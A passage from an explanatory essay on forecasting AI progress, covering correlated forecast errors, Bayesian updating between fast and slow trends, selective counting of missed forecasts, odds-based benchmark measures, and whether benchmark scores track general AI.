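or about 1 in 110, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they were fully independent. A forecaster with perfectly reasonable probabilities would still be wrong about all four fairly often, because one low estimate of the pace affects them all.

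The same numbers show how much each miss should change a forecast. As in the earlier examples, the target question has a 60% chance of resolving yes if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow.

| Results so far | Weight on fast progress | Chance of the next result | Forecast for the target question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| One | 55% | 33% | 42% |
| Two | 93% | 52% | 57% |
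| Three | 99% | 55% | 60% |

The first two results account for nearly all of the change in the forecast. After three, a fourth would hardly move it, although a forecaster who had never revised would still give that result a 10% chance and be as surprised as before. A long list of missed benchmark forecasts can therefore show that a forecaster stopped learning, but each further miss adds little evidence that progress is fast.

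A run of errors in one direction can also follow from sensible uncertainty. Todd explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or progress would return to its old pace, so he often forecast a point halfway between. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the old pace was about 6 points a year and the new one about 14. Someone who thought them equally likely would forecast 10 and be off by about 4 points whichever pace held, and their errors on every related question would be in the same direction.

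Forecasters should not keep giving the slower and faster trends equal weight for long. If a year's rise has a typical error of 4 points and the index rises by 14, that rise was about seven times as likely on the faster trend as on the slower one. The weight on the faster trend then goes from 50% to 88%, and the forecast for the next year's rise goes from 10 points to 13. Todd says he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

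### Which misses people count

People usually hear about the forecasts that went most wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives a 10% chance to each of 200 AI achievements, and 20 of them happen. A published list of those 20 would look like proof of serious bias, but judging the crowd also requires knowing about the 180 that didn't happen. Assuming no change worked well in the 2022 tournament partly because many of the questions were about improbable events that didn't happen.

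Reviewing forecasts before their deadline can also make them seem too low overall. In October, Todd scored some forecasts for the end of 2026. If AI passes a forecast score before the deadline, the forecast was too low, but a forecast that is too high can fail only at the deadline. Suppose that five of ten forecasts will turn out too low and five too high. By October, AI might have passed four of the five low ones, and a review would find four errors, all of them forecasts that were too low. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may be too high, but it had not yet failed when he did the scoring.

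This can't explain a FrontierMath score of 94% against a forecast of 32%. The size of that error matters more than the number of errors Todd lists. Of his formal forecasts, three were within the ranges he gave and two were far too low, but two misses would fall on the same side half the time by chance.

Reviewers can avoid the problem by comparing actual AI progress with the progress forecast for the date of the review. The AI Futures Project's pace figure does this, so it can show progress behind a scenario as easily as ahead of it. The other solution is to choose the questions in advance and score them all after they resolve.

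### Raising the expected pace

Reacting more strongly to the next announcement is the wrong correction for forecasters who have expected too little progress. A simple example shows why. Suppose a capability index rises by an average of 10 points every half-year, give or take 4, but a forecaster expects a rise of only 5 and starts each new forecast from the latest score. The table compares three policies.

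| Policy | Average error after half a year | Typical error after half a year | Average error after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep expecting 5 points | 5 too low | 6.4 | 20 too low |
| Expect 5, and add the latest surprise again | None | 5.7 | 15 too low |
| Expect 10 points | None | 4.0 | None |

Adding the surprise again removes the average error for the next reading, because the surprises average 5 points. But it also adds the random part of each surprise, so a lucky score makes the forecast too high and an unlucky one makes it too low. Over two years, adding the surprise again makes up only 5 of the missing 20 points, while raising the expected pace corrects the forecast at every time horizon.

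Stronger reactions would also apply to bad news. In the earlier example with fast and slow progress, missing an expected high score should lower the forecast from 40% to 30%. A forecaster who squares every likelihood ratio to make up for past caution would lower it to 24%. Amplifying only the good news would avoid the larger drop but violate conservation of expected evidence.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their assumed doubling time for METR's time horizon, and so expected faster progress. An aggregator can also revise its expected pace by asking its members what yearly rise they expect, instead of adjusting their probabilities after each announcement.

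Todd had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Odds are a useful measure here because a score of 60% cannot double. On Epoch AI's tests, the best FrontierMath score rose from about 19% for o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which tripled the odds of solving a problem. Another tripling in 2026 would have produced 67%, a much better forecast than 32% but still far below the 94% that AI reached by September. Measuring progress in odds and assuming the old pace would continue would have removed less than two thirds of the error in percentage points. The rest came from faster progress.

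Past results don't justify raising every forecast about AI by some fixed amount. Prieto cites a 2021 review that found weak signs that Metaculus had predicted faster progress than occurred, and some forecasters were too optimistic about 2025. Past errors are also a poor guide to a forecast that has already been adjusted for them. A reader who moves Sentinel's forecast of 2028 earlier because forecasters always underestimate AI may be correcting for the same error twice.

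In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised people who had updated too late, but also worried that some were overreacting to METR's report on Anthropic. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project called it likely. The same person can make both mistakes, by updating too late and then treating one report as conclusive.

### From benchmarks to broader questions

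Someone can accept all these misses and still leave a forecast of general AI unchanged if they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing. RE-Bench, for example, tests well-defined tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves huge bodies of code and many tasks at once. Epoch AI points to a disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI, and less about how fast the scores will rise.

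The data partly support this reply. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 forecast higher scores than others, but their forecasts were no more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks. So the short-term forecasting record gives little reason to trust either side in the debate about general AI. Todd adds that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected.

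AI revenue is harder for sceptics to dismiss than benchmark scores, because customers pay for what AI does outside a test. Epoch AI's respondents underestimated revenue by more than they underestimated most benchmarks. But revenue is a poor measure of general ability, since a system that excelled only at programming could earn a great deal.

A forecaster can account for both arguments by estimating separately how fast AI improves and how capable it must become for the target event to happen. Suppose they expect the event when the capabilities index reaches 200. The index stood at 174 in November 2026, so the event is 2.6 years away if the index rises 10 points a year, or 1.9 years away if it rises 14. If the forecaster has learned from recent models that high scores translate poorly into useful work, they may raise the requirement to 240, which puts the event 4.7 years away even at 14 points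 a year.

That revision needs its own evidence, such as models that score well but fail at ordinary jobs. Raising the requirement every time AI approaches it would keep the forecast date fixed regardless of progress. Some of the tournament's questions for 2030 will test the broader forecasts more directly. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.
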